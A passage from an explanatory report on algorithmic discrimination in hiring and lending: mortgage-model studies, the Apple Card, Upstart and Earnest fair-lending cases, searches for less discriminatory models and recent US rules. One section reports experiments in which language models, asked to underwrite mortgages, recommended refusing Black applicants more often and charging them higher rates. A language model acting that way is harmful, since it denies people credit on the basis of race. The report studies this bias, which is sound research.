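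DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadlines and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some.

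That position may change. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of DCWP in 2026, and the mayor has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

### Newer state laws

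Several states have since passed their own rules on automated hiring, but these mostly forbid discriminatory results or require employers to tell people about a tool, without making employers publish selection rates.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses of AI in those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered automated systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that spell out disparate-impact liability under state law, including for automated hiring tools.

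Colorado went furthest, with a 2024 act that would have required organisations to manage the risks of discrimination by high-risk systems, but the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law calls for transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, provided that the attorney general has finished the necessary rules. Enforcement may start later because xAI, an AI company, has challenged the state in court. LawFuel reported that a stay bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on the company's request for an injunction.

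Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed in May 2026, requires employers to disclose their use of automated tools in employment decisions. It does not require them to assess the tools' risks, and the disclosure requirement applies only to systems deployed from 1 October 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the act (ArentFox Schiff, *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*), so an applicant who never received the disclosure could not sue under it.

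## Mortgage lending: what better prediction does for different groups

Mortgage lenders later see which borrowers repay, so researchers can at least partly test how well a lending model predicts, which New York's audits do not do for hiring tools. US lenders also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. With both kinds of data, researchers can work out what happens to each group when a more accurate model replaces a cruder one.

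### From a formula to a forest

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison with nearly ten million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The data included each borrower's income, credit score, loan size and race, and whether the borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind within three years.

The cruder model was logistic regression, which lenders have long used. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. In its basic form, a small down payment raises the odds of default by the same factor for every borrower, whatever their credit score.

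The newer model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the credit score is below 660 and, if so, whether the loan exceeds 90% of the home's value. Its prediction for a borrower is the default rate among past borrowers with the same answers. A forest can learn that a small down payment raises the risk of default much more for borrowers with low credit scores than for those with high ones.

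The forest predicted default more accurately, but a more accurate model can't lower everyone's predicted risk. If both models are right on average, their predictions must add up to the same number of defaults. Suppose a crude model gives 200 borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, a 10% chance of default. A better model gives 120 of them a 5% chance and 80 a 17.5% chance, which still makes 20 expected defaults. If 70 of the safer borrowers belong to group A and 50 to group B, A's average predicted risk falls to 8.75% and B's rises to 11.25%. This can happen even if the model doesn't use group membership. Because the better model's predictions are correct in this example, the crude model underestimated B's risk and overestimated A's.

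Real borrowers showed a similar pattern. In a summary of their work, Fuster and colleagues report that about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers looked safer under the new model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

The researchers then simulated a market in which competing lenders charge each borrower just enough to cover the predicted risk. With the random forest, interest rates differed more both between and within groups, but approval rates differed less between groups. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers explain that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whether to grant a mortgage.

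A lender with a crude model refuses a whole category of applicants if their average risk is too high. A lender with a better model can pick out the safer applicants in that category and lend to them, and groups that the crude model often refused have the most to gain. Some Black and Hispanic families would get a mortgage they could not have had before, while others would pay more for one they could have had anyway.

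### Flexibility or a guess at race

A flexible model might produce these differences by inferring borrowers' race from combinations of other features, or simply by fitting the relationship between finances and default more closely, as in the example with groups A and B.

To separate these explanations, Fuster and colleagues first added race to the logistic regression. Inferring race can't be more accurate than having it as an input, so the resulting change in predictions indicates how much inferring race could contribute. They then switched to a random forest that also included race, and attributed the remaining change, which was most of the total, to flexibility. Reversing the steps would have given different numbers but the same broad answer.

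Banning the use of race and its closest proxies would therefore probably have done little to stop rates from diverging, because most of the divergence came from what the model learned about borrowers' risk, not from its ability to infer their race.

### Thin and noisy credit files

Even a very good model is limited by what credit files contain. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit bureau records for 50 million people to test VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who did not default had a better score than a randomly chosen person who did. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority mortgage applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest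 incomes and 0.868 for everyone else.

The problem might have come from the score's formula, perhaps because its makers had fitted it mainly to data on white borrowers. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the files of 364,979 applicants. The most accurate used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
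|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, fitted to each group separately | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, with both groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Machine learning improved predictions of default by about the same amount for minority and other applicants, leaving the gap in accuracy almost unchanged. Using a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight did not narrow the gap either. The same facts in an applicant's file seem to predict default in much the same way for both groups, but minority applicants' files contain fewer useful facts.

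Many of these files are thin, covering few accounts or few years. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Such differences accounted for about half of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to foresee in disadvantaged groups, though their evidence is only suggestive.

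A thin credit file can hurt an applicant in two ways. One late payment from many years ago can do outsized damage, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A good record also counts for less, because a lender that knows little about an applicant has to rely more on what it knows about applicants in general.

Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and the average applicant has an 85% chance. Two applicants each have a 95% chance, and each one's credit file indicates 95%, but one file is long and the other is short. The lender gives the long file 80% of the weight and the average 20%, estimates a 93% chance, and approves the loan. It gives the short file only 40% of the weight and the average 60%, so it estimates 89% and refuses.

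Poor information can also help an applicant. If the threshold were 82%, someone with an 80% chance of repaying would be estimated at 81% with the long file and 83% with the short one, and so would get a loan only with the short file. Noise pulls every estimate towards the average. Lenders therefore reject some good borrowers when the average applicant falls below the threshold, and approve some weak ones when the average applicant is above it.

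In Blattner and Nelson's data, lenders approved 37.4% of minority applicants and 54.5% of others. The researchers estimated that if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else, minority approvals would rise to 45.4%, cutting the gap from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. The rate of mistaken refusals would fall from 9.7% to 6.0%, and the rate of mistaken approvals from 14.1% to 5.1%.

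More precise scores would do much less for low-income applicants, whose approval gap would shrink only from 17.8 points to 17.0. Lenders would make fewer bad loans to them, but the estimated rate of mistaken refusals would rise from 6.2% to 8.6%. Better data is therefore not a general remedy for unequal approval rates, and the often-quoted "half" from this study applies only to minority applicants. That broad category includes Asian applicants, whom Fuster and colleagues found to gain from machine learning about as often as white applicants.

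The simulation also does not show where the better data would come from, given that people whom lenders reject cannot build a credit history by repaying a loan.

### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because past decisions determine which applicants have a label, meaning a known outcome. Refused applicants also differ from those who got loans, since lenders do not refuse people at random.

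Suppose 100 applicants have low credit scores, and 70 of them would repay. A loan officer approves the 20 who have large savings, and 19 of these repay. A model trained on the lender's records, without information about savings, will predict that 95% of people with low scores repay. But only 51 of the 80 applicants the officer refused would have repaid, or 64%. Fuster and colleagues also trained their models on loans that lenders had made, so their finding about approvals is less certain than their finding about people who already had mortgages.

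Blattner and Nelson tried two ways around the problem. One was to look at how unsuccessful mortgage applicants handled other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. Within two years, 36.2% of them were at least 90 days late on some debt, compared with 9.5% of successful applicants. But other debts are only a rough guide to how someone would repay a mortgage. Among people who did get a mortgage, only 42% of those who fell seriously behind on other debts also fell seriously behind on the mortgage. This method also leaves out many of the people with the least credit history, because 9% of unsuccessful applicants had no other credit.

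Their other method used the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their whole local community. Banks lend more freely in eligible areas just before regulators examine them under the act, and the extra loans go to applicants they would otherwise narrowly refuse. These marginal borrowers should default more often than the bank's average borrower if the bank can tell good risks from bad, and equally often if it can't.

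Among non-minority borrowers, 6.3% of marginal borrowers defaulted, compared with 4.2% on average. Among minority borrowers, the rates were 6.9% and 5.5%. The smaller difference among minority borrowers fits the idea that lenders know less about minority applicants, but both marginal rates have margins of error of several percentage points. The estimate for marginal low-income borrowers, 13.8%, is consistent with anything from about zero to 29%. The simulation of more precise scores uses these rates, so its results for low-income applicants are especially uncertain.

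### Interest rates at online lenders

Human loan officers can add prejudice to a score's errors, and online lending might be expected to remove that prejudice. By 2018, Quicken's Rocket Mortgage was the largest-volume mortgage product in the United States, and 45% of the country's largest mortgage lenders offered loans online or through an app, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*.

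To find out whether lenders charge minority borrowers more, researchers must rule out differences in risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) does this using mortgages on which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take on the default risk. The companies charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, default risk gives the lender no reason to charge one of them more.

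Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. In their 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues put the gap on home purchase loans at 7.9 basis points, or 0.079 percentage points. On a $200,000 loan, that is about $158 in extra interest in the first year.

The draft also found that the gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders than at face-to-face lenders. The published version, however, found similar gaps at online and other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It found smaller gaps at online lenders only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many borrowers with low credit scores or small down payments.

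Pricing software could produce such a gap without any information about race. If it charges more to customers who are unlikely to compare offers, and minority borrowers have fewer lenders nearby or less time to shop around, they will pay more on average.

The gap may be smaller than Bartlett and colleagues' draft suggested. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, looked at loans from 2018 and 2019 and found unexplained interest rate differences of one basis point for Black borrowers and two for Hispanic borrowers. That is $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Unexplained differences in upfront fees added $40 and $80, respectively.

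### The dispute over denials

Bartlett and colleagues' draft also estimated that, without discrimination, lenders would have approved between 740,000 and 1.3 million more applications from minority applicants from 2009 to 2015. It estimated that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals. Two years later The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, published an analysis of more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans in 2019. Martinez and Kirchner's *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms* reported that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants who were similar on 17 factors. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

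Industry groups objected that the 17 factors did not include credit scores, which the government leaves out of the public data. This objection is serious because in the confidential version of the data, which Bhutta and colleagues had access to, the average credit score of Black applicants was over 40 points lower than that of white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues also criticize Bartlett and colleagues for not accounting for credit scores when estimating denial gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points.

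In 2018 and 2019 lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts relative to income and loans relative to home value. They also accounted for the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal agencies provide, which do not use race. This left an unexplained gap in refusal rates of two percentage points for Black applicants and about one point each for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A similar study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about eight points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

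If lenders refuse 9% of white applicants and 11% of comparable Black applicants, the Black applicants are 22% more likely to be refused. That is still a disadvantage, but much smaller than 80%.

Bhutta and colleagues think that even two points overstates unequal treatment, because they could not see everything lenders saw, such as applicants' savings. They measured how strict each lender was with white applicants and found that the strictest lenders had the largest unexplained racial gaps, while the most lenient had almost none. Strict lenders could produce this pattern by enforcing standards on savings that fewer minority applicants met. But prejudice could also produce it, since a lender that approves nearly everyone has little chance to discriminate. The stricter lenders' loans also performed better than the recorded risk factors would predict, which is stronger evidence for Bhutta and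 colleagues' view.

The same researchers found signs of unequal treatment elsewhere. Minority borrowers who got a mortgage received worse service. For example, their loans were less likely to close on time. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, and some applicants may have had less help with their paperwork.

The evidence favours Bhutta and colleagues on how lenders treat applicants with the same credit score. Blattner and Nelson's results indicate that the score is not equally accurate for everyone, which that evidence does not rule out. When a lender refuses a creditworthy applicant because their credit file contains too little history, Bhutta and colleagues count the denial as explained, while Blattner and Nelson count it as a mistake.

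Plaintiffs face a similar difficulty in court. In a case against Wells Fargo, minority applicants pointed to unequal denial rates, but on 5 August 2025 a federal court in California declined to let them sue as a class. They had not presented class-wide evidence that the bank caused the disparity, according to Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025).

### Language models and identical loan files

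Researchers can avoid the problem of missing risk factors by writing the loan files themselves, as in the paired-résumé tests. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took real loan applications, varied the race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. They found that the models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. They estimated that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval.

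The gap was largest for applicants with low scores and for risky loans, probably because more of these cases were borderline. When the researchers told the model to use no bias, the gap in approvals almost disappeared.

This was a test of what might happen, since lenders were not then relying on AI for key mortgage decisions, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. In an extended version from August 2025, Bowen and colleagues also signalled race indirectly, through the borrower's name and location. They again found more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants, across several generations of models from three leading developers, and simple instructions again reduced the gaps. They presented the work to the American Finance Association in January 2026.

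These results are the opposite of those in most of the recent hiring audits, where models more often favoured Black applicants. An audit of a model's hiring decisions is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat borrowers. The simple instructions that worked in the mortgage experiment also may not work in real lending systems. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, such instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer, and a lender's system would also contain many details that the mortgage experiment left out.

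## Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest: how credit models are tested for discrimination

Mortgage lenders report their applicants' race, but most other lenders do not know it. Anyone who tests a credit card or personal loan for racial discrimination therefore has to estimate each applicant's race before comparing outcomes between groups. Some of the most detailed public evidence on such tests comes from inquiries into the Apple Card, the lending platform Upstart and the student lender Earnest.

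### Couples with different credit limits

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. The bank set the credit policy and decided each application. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. PaymentsJournal identifies him as Hansson and quotes a reply from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose limit was ten times his wife's. Within days Goldman Sachs had raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

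The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) used regression to analyse applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. Regression can estimate how much sex matters among applicants who are otherwise alike. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no policy of judging women differently, and Goldman Sachs could explain every decision behind the complaints the department received, using factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments.

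Many of the couples shared bank accounts but had different credit files. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The department called it a common misconception that spouses who share their finances are entitled to equal terms.

These findings are good evidence against the charge that Goldman Sachs held women to a stricter standard, but weaker evidence on whether its rules had a disparate impact. Suppose a bank offers $10,000 to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. If 80% of married men and 50% of married women have such a mortgage, the men's limits average $8,800 and the women's $7,000. A regression that accounts for mortgages would show no gap, because men and women with the same mortgage status get the same limit. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact would start from the $1,800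 difference and ask whether another rule could predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap.

The department also concluded that there was no unlawful disparate impact. But it did not publish approval rates or average credit limits for men and women, list the factors in its regression, or describe any search for a less discriminatory model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the overall gap was or whether Goldman Sachs could have reduced it.

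For some months, Goldman Sachs let certain applicants with little or no credit history submit records of their Apple device purchases, and it gave those it approved credit limits of up to $2,500. It ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Upstart, which has run its lending platform since 2014, uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, based partly on applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended certain colleges serving Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model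 as an independent monitor.

Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also began comparing minority-serving colleges with each other. It defined these as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates earn $40,000 on average at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 at others, the model treats a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college outside that group whose graduates earn $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average. The monitor did not test the effects of these changes.

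The second of the monitor's four reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), explains how the monitor determined applicants' age, sex and race. It took age from the date of birth and inferred sex from the first name. It estimated race from surname and address, using a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood with 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 4,000 of its white residents. The address multiplies the odds that the applicant is Black by four, which raises the estimate from 50% to 80%. When calculating approval rates, the monitor then counts this person as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

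Like the age estimates in Mobley's case, these fractions can hide part of a gap. Suppose all applicants are either Black or white, and half of them are 80% likely to be Black while the other half are 20% likely. In both halves, the lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. The overall approval rates are then 44% in the first half and 56% in the second. Weighting these rates by the fractions gives estimates of 46.4% for Black applicants and 53.6% for white ones, a ratio of 0.87. The estimate would be right only if Black and white applicants with the same surname and address were approved at the same rate.

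### Measuring the gap and checking the features

Upstart's model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early. A pricing program converts the prediction into an interest rate, and Upstart refuses the applicant if that rate exceeds every available lender's maximum. Unlike New York's regulator, the monitor compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. Ordinary credit criteria can cause a gap in approval rates, and the monitor thought adjusting for them would wrongly assume that no better criteria exist.

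If a group's impact ratio was below 0.90, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory model. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule used in hiring, because a lender can change an automated model and test the result more easily than an employer can change a selection procedure. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters examined between early 2021 and early 2022. No other group's ratio was below 0.90. The public reports omit the exact figures.

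The threshold also keeps a small decline for one group from blocking a large improvement for another. In one of Relman Colfax's examples, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against lowering any group's ratio would exclude this model, but the monitor might accept it because the ratio for women stays well above 0.90.

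The monitor separately looked for features that predicted default mainly because they revealed a protected trait. It found none for race, national origin or sex. Some features were good predictors of whether an applicant was at least 62, but that did not seem to be the main reason they predicted default. Lenders can make such features less revealing of age by, for example, treating every account more than ten years old as exactly ten years old. The monitor tested features one at a time, so it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless-looking features into an accurate predictor of race.

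Lenders can also measure what a feature adds by fitting the model again without it. Here are invented results for a student lender, with accuracy measured by the area under the curve (AUC), as in the mortgage studies:

| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.800 | 0.78 |
| Without the school's default rate | 0.799 | 0.86 |
| Without income | 0.740 | 0.85 |

Dropping either income or the school's default rate narrows the gap by about the same amount, but dropping income makes the predictions much worse. The lender could therefore drop the school's default rate with almost no loss of accuracy. Testing features one at a time can still miss good combinations. Because 50 features can form more than a quadrillion combinations, the monitor used an optimisation program to search for promising ones. It also varied the settings that control how the model learns.

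### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Suppose a lender can make 1,000 loans and has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Any reasonable model approves the same 900 strong applicants, 480 from A and 420 from B. The remaining 100 loans could go to people who have held the same job for years, 80 of them from A, or to people with good rent records, 70 of them from B. In either case, 85 of the 100 would repay.

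| | Model that favours long employment | Model that favours rent records |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 560 | 510 |
| Approved from B | 440 | 490 |
| Impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Last 100 borrowers who repay | 85 | 85 |

The models are equally accurate, but only one would pass the four-fifths rule. If the lender's old files happened to show that 86 people with long employment had repaid and 84 with good rent records had, a program that maximised accuracy would choose the model with the larger gap, without anyone having decided that the larger gap was worth it.

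Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of multiplicity, a less discriminatory model is available in nearly all cases of disparate impact, and that companies should have a duty to look for one because plaintiffs are badly placed to do so. But a search might achieve little. If only the last ten loans in the example were in doubt, the choice of model would barely change the ratio.

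### The dispute over Upstart's alternative

The monitor's search produced many candidates, of which it examined two closely in its third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). It compared them with Upstart's existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
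| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Under either alternative, Upstart would arrange more loans and earn more in fees, but its partners would bear the losses. The question was how much extra error Upstart had to tolerate.

To estimate its error, Upstart divides past loans into equal parts, fits the model to all but one part, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. These invented results show how Upstart and the monitor could reach opposite conclusions from the same test:

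| Part left out | Existing model's error | Alternative's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 |

The existing model's results vary so much between parts that its average has a standard error of 10 points, the same as the monitor calculated for Upstart's real model. The monitor would therefore accept any alternative with an average below 1,010, including this one. By the same standard, it considered Model 2 acceptable and Model 4 unacceptable. Upstart compares the models part by part and would reject the alternative, because it is four to six points worse on every part.

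Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some batches of loans are harder for any model to predict, but a consistent five-point loss in accuracy is still a loss. The monitor's range is also wider for lenders with less data, so a lender with fewer loans would have to accept a larger loss in accuracy.

But a real loss of accuracy can be too small to matter. Under the official commentary on federal credit rules at the time, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Upstart had tuned its model to minimise the same error it used to judge alternatives, so a rule against any increase in that error would exclude nearly every alternative. Relman Colfax reported that some other lenders accept larger losses of accuracy than it was recommending.

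The estimated 3.6% loss of profit measures the cost of Model 2 more directly. That loss may not be trivial, and Upstart argued that the company depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. However, the estimate assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct, and the monitor found signs that this model overestimated defaults.

The monitor also checked whether a small advantage in accuracy would last. Using loans from before December 2018, it fitted one model with all of Upstart's features and a less discriminatory one with some removed. On other loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and it was lower in two of the five parts of that data. Much of the first model's advantage may therefore have been specific to the earlier period. However, this was a single comparison,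 and the monitor had used loans from the test period when deciding which features to remove.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but refused to treat falling within the range as sufficient reason to accept an alternative. Upstart proposed its own method, which the monitor did not validate, as Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* also notes. The monitor knew of no court decision that settled the dispute.

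### How far a search can go

Lenders vary widely in how thoroughly they search for fairer models. Practitioners quoted in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) complained that regulators had given them no concrete standards. Some companies build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance, while others do much less.

A company might also object that it can never prove it has searched enough, because the next model might be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a rule for when to stop. A lender can refit the same kind of model many times from different random starting points, which gives similar accuracy but different gaps between groups. It can then estimate how much further attempts would reduce the gap. After 100 such models, the next one has only about a 1% chance of having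 a smaller gap than all of them.

That calculation applies only to models produced in the same way. A different type of model might do better on the first attempt. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore recommends searching across model types as well as within one, and uses mortgage lending as its test case.

An improvement on old files may also fail to carry over to new applicants. Suppose a plaintiff looks up 20 people from group B whom a lender's model would have refused but who repaid, and writes a rule that approves those 20 by name. On the old files, the rule is fairer and more accurate than the lender's model, but it is useless for anyone else. A fair comparison therefore needs held-out data, meaning records that nobody used to build either model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that no purely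 numerical definition can work without such data, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness.

Even held-out data are limited, so a small improvement may be due to chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a better alternative exists. The test requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, with a real improvement in one of these respects. Model 2 would fail this test unless its extra error was due to chance.

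### Earnest's school default rates and immigration rule

Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law, and the allegations remain unproven.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes a refinancing model whose features and weights people had chosen by hand. Until September 2017, one feature was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's school. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could therefore get different scores because borrowers from their schools had defaulted at different rates. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than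 white ones. It did not publish the size of the gap or say how much the feature improved the predictions, so outsiders cannot assess the model as the monitor assessed Upstart's.

Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, according to the office. Until 2018 its underwriters could override the model, for example by offering a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office said that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. It alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate earlier decisions. If so, the model risked repeating any bias in those decisions, as happened at St George's.

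Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders), before assessing whether they could repay. The office alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin.

Applicants would have had trouble discovering some of this. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, but Earnest's staff chose reasons from a menu that left out some of the education features its model used. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest agreed to correct its notices, drop the immigration rule, stop using schools' default rates and rankings, and test its models every year.

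### The federal rule of April 2026

Massachusetts had relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, arguing that violating it also violated state consumer law. On 22 April 2026, nine months after the settlement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Since 1977 Regulation B had said that Congress intended courts to apply the approach from *Griggs* to credit.

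The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a neutral feature now violates the federal rule only if a lender designs or uses it as a proxy to intentionally help or harm a protected group. Earnest's use of schools' default rates would probably be lawful under this standard without evidence of such intent.

The bureau mainly argues that the regulation must follow the wording of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The act has no clause like the one in Title VII about practices that deprive people of opportunities. This matters because the Supreme Court held in a 2015 housing case that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose.

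The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that "on the basis of" is compatible with impact claims. It adds that congressional committees endorsed the *Griggs* approach when they wrote the credit law, and that Congress later amended the act several times without rejecting that approach. The history is the stronger argument, because the Title VII provision in *Griggs* also contained words about lost opportunities that the credit law lacks. But a judge who relies mainly on the text may give committee reports little weight. Under *Loper Bright*, courts need not defer to either the bureau's new interpretation or its old one.

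The rule also limits special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders may offer credit to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. Upstart had proposed a similar programme during its dispute with the monitor, offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants based partly on where they lived, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

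The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 to overturn the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with the act, that the bureau did not properly assess the costs or answer the objections among more than 60,000 comments, and that the bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue it. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League, which sued in a Massachusetts federal court in October, also objects to the limits on special-purpose programmes and to a narrower ban on discouraging applicants. Neither court appears to have ruled yet.

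Berry reported that the Federal Trade Commission decided in August to stop enforcing disparate impact. The decision widened the gap in federal enforcement. Upstart's monitor had urged the commission to encourage better testing by lenders that banking regulators do not supervise.

### Where impact claims remain possible

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages, home-equity loans and loans for home improvements. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but NCLC argues that repeal would not end them because the Supreme Court recognised them under the act itself.

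Applicants for credit cards, student loans and most personal loans now have to rely mainly on state law to challenge disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law still covers disparate impact. State courts interpret their own statutes, so they don't have to follow the federal bureau. A new disparate-impact claim over the Apple Card or Earnest's student loans could therefore succeed in some states even if the federal rule survives.

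## Scoring by sex, age and language in Finland and Austria

Scoring formulas in two European cases explicitly used protected traits. A Finnish lender gave applicants points based on their sex and mother tongue, and Austria's public employment service published a model that lowered jobseekers' scores if they were women or over 50.
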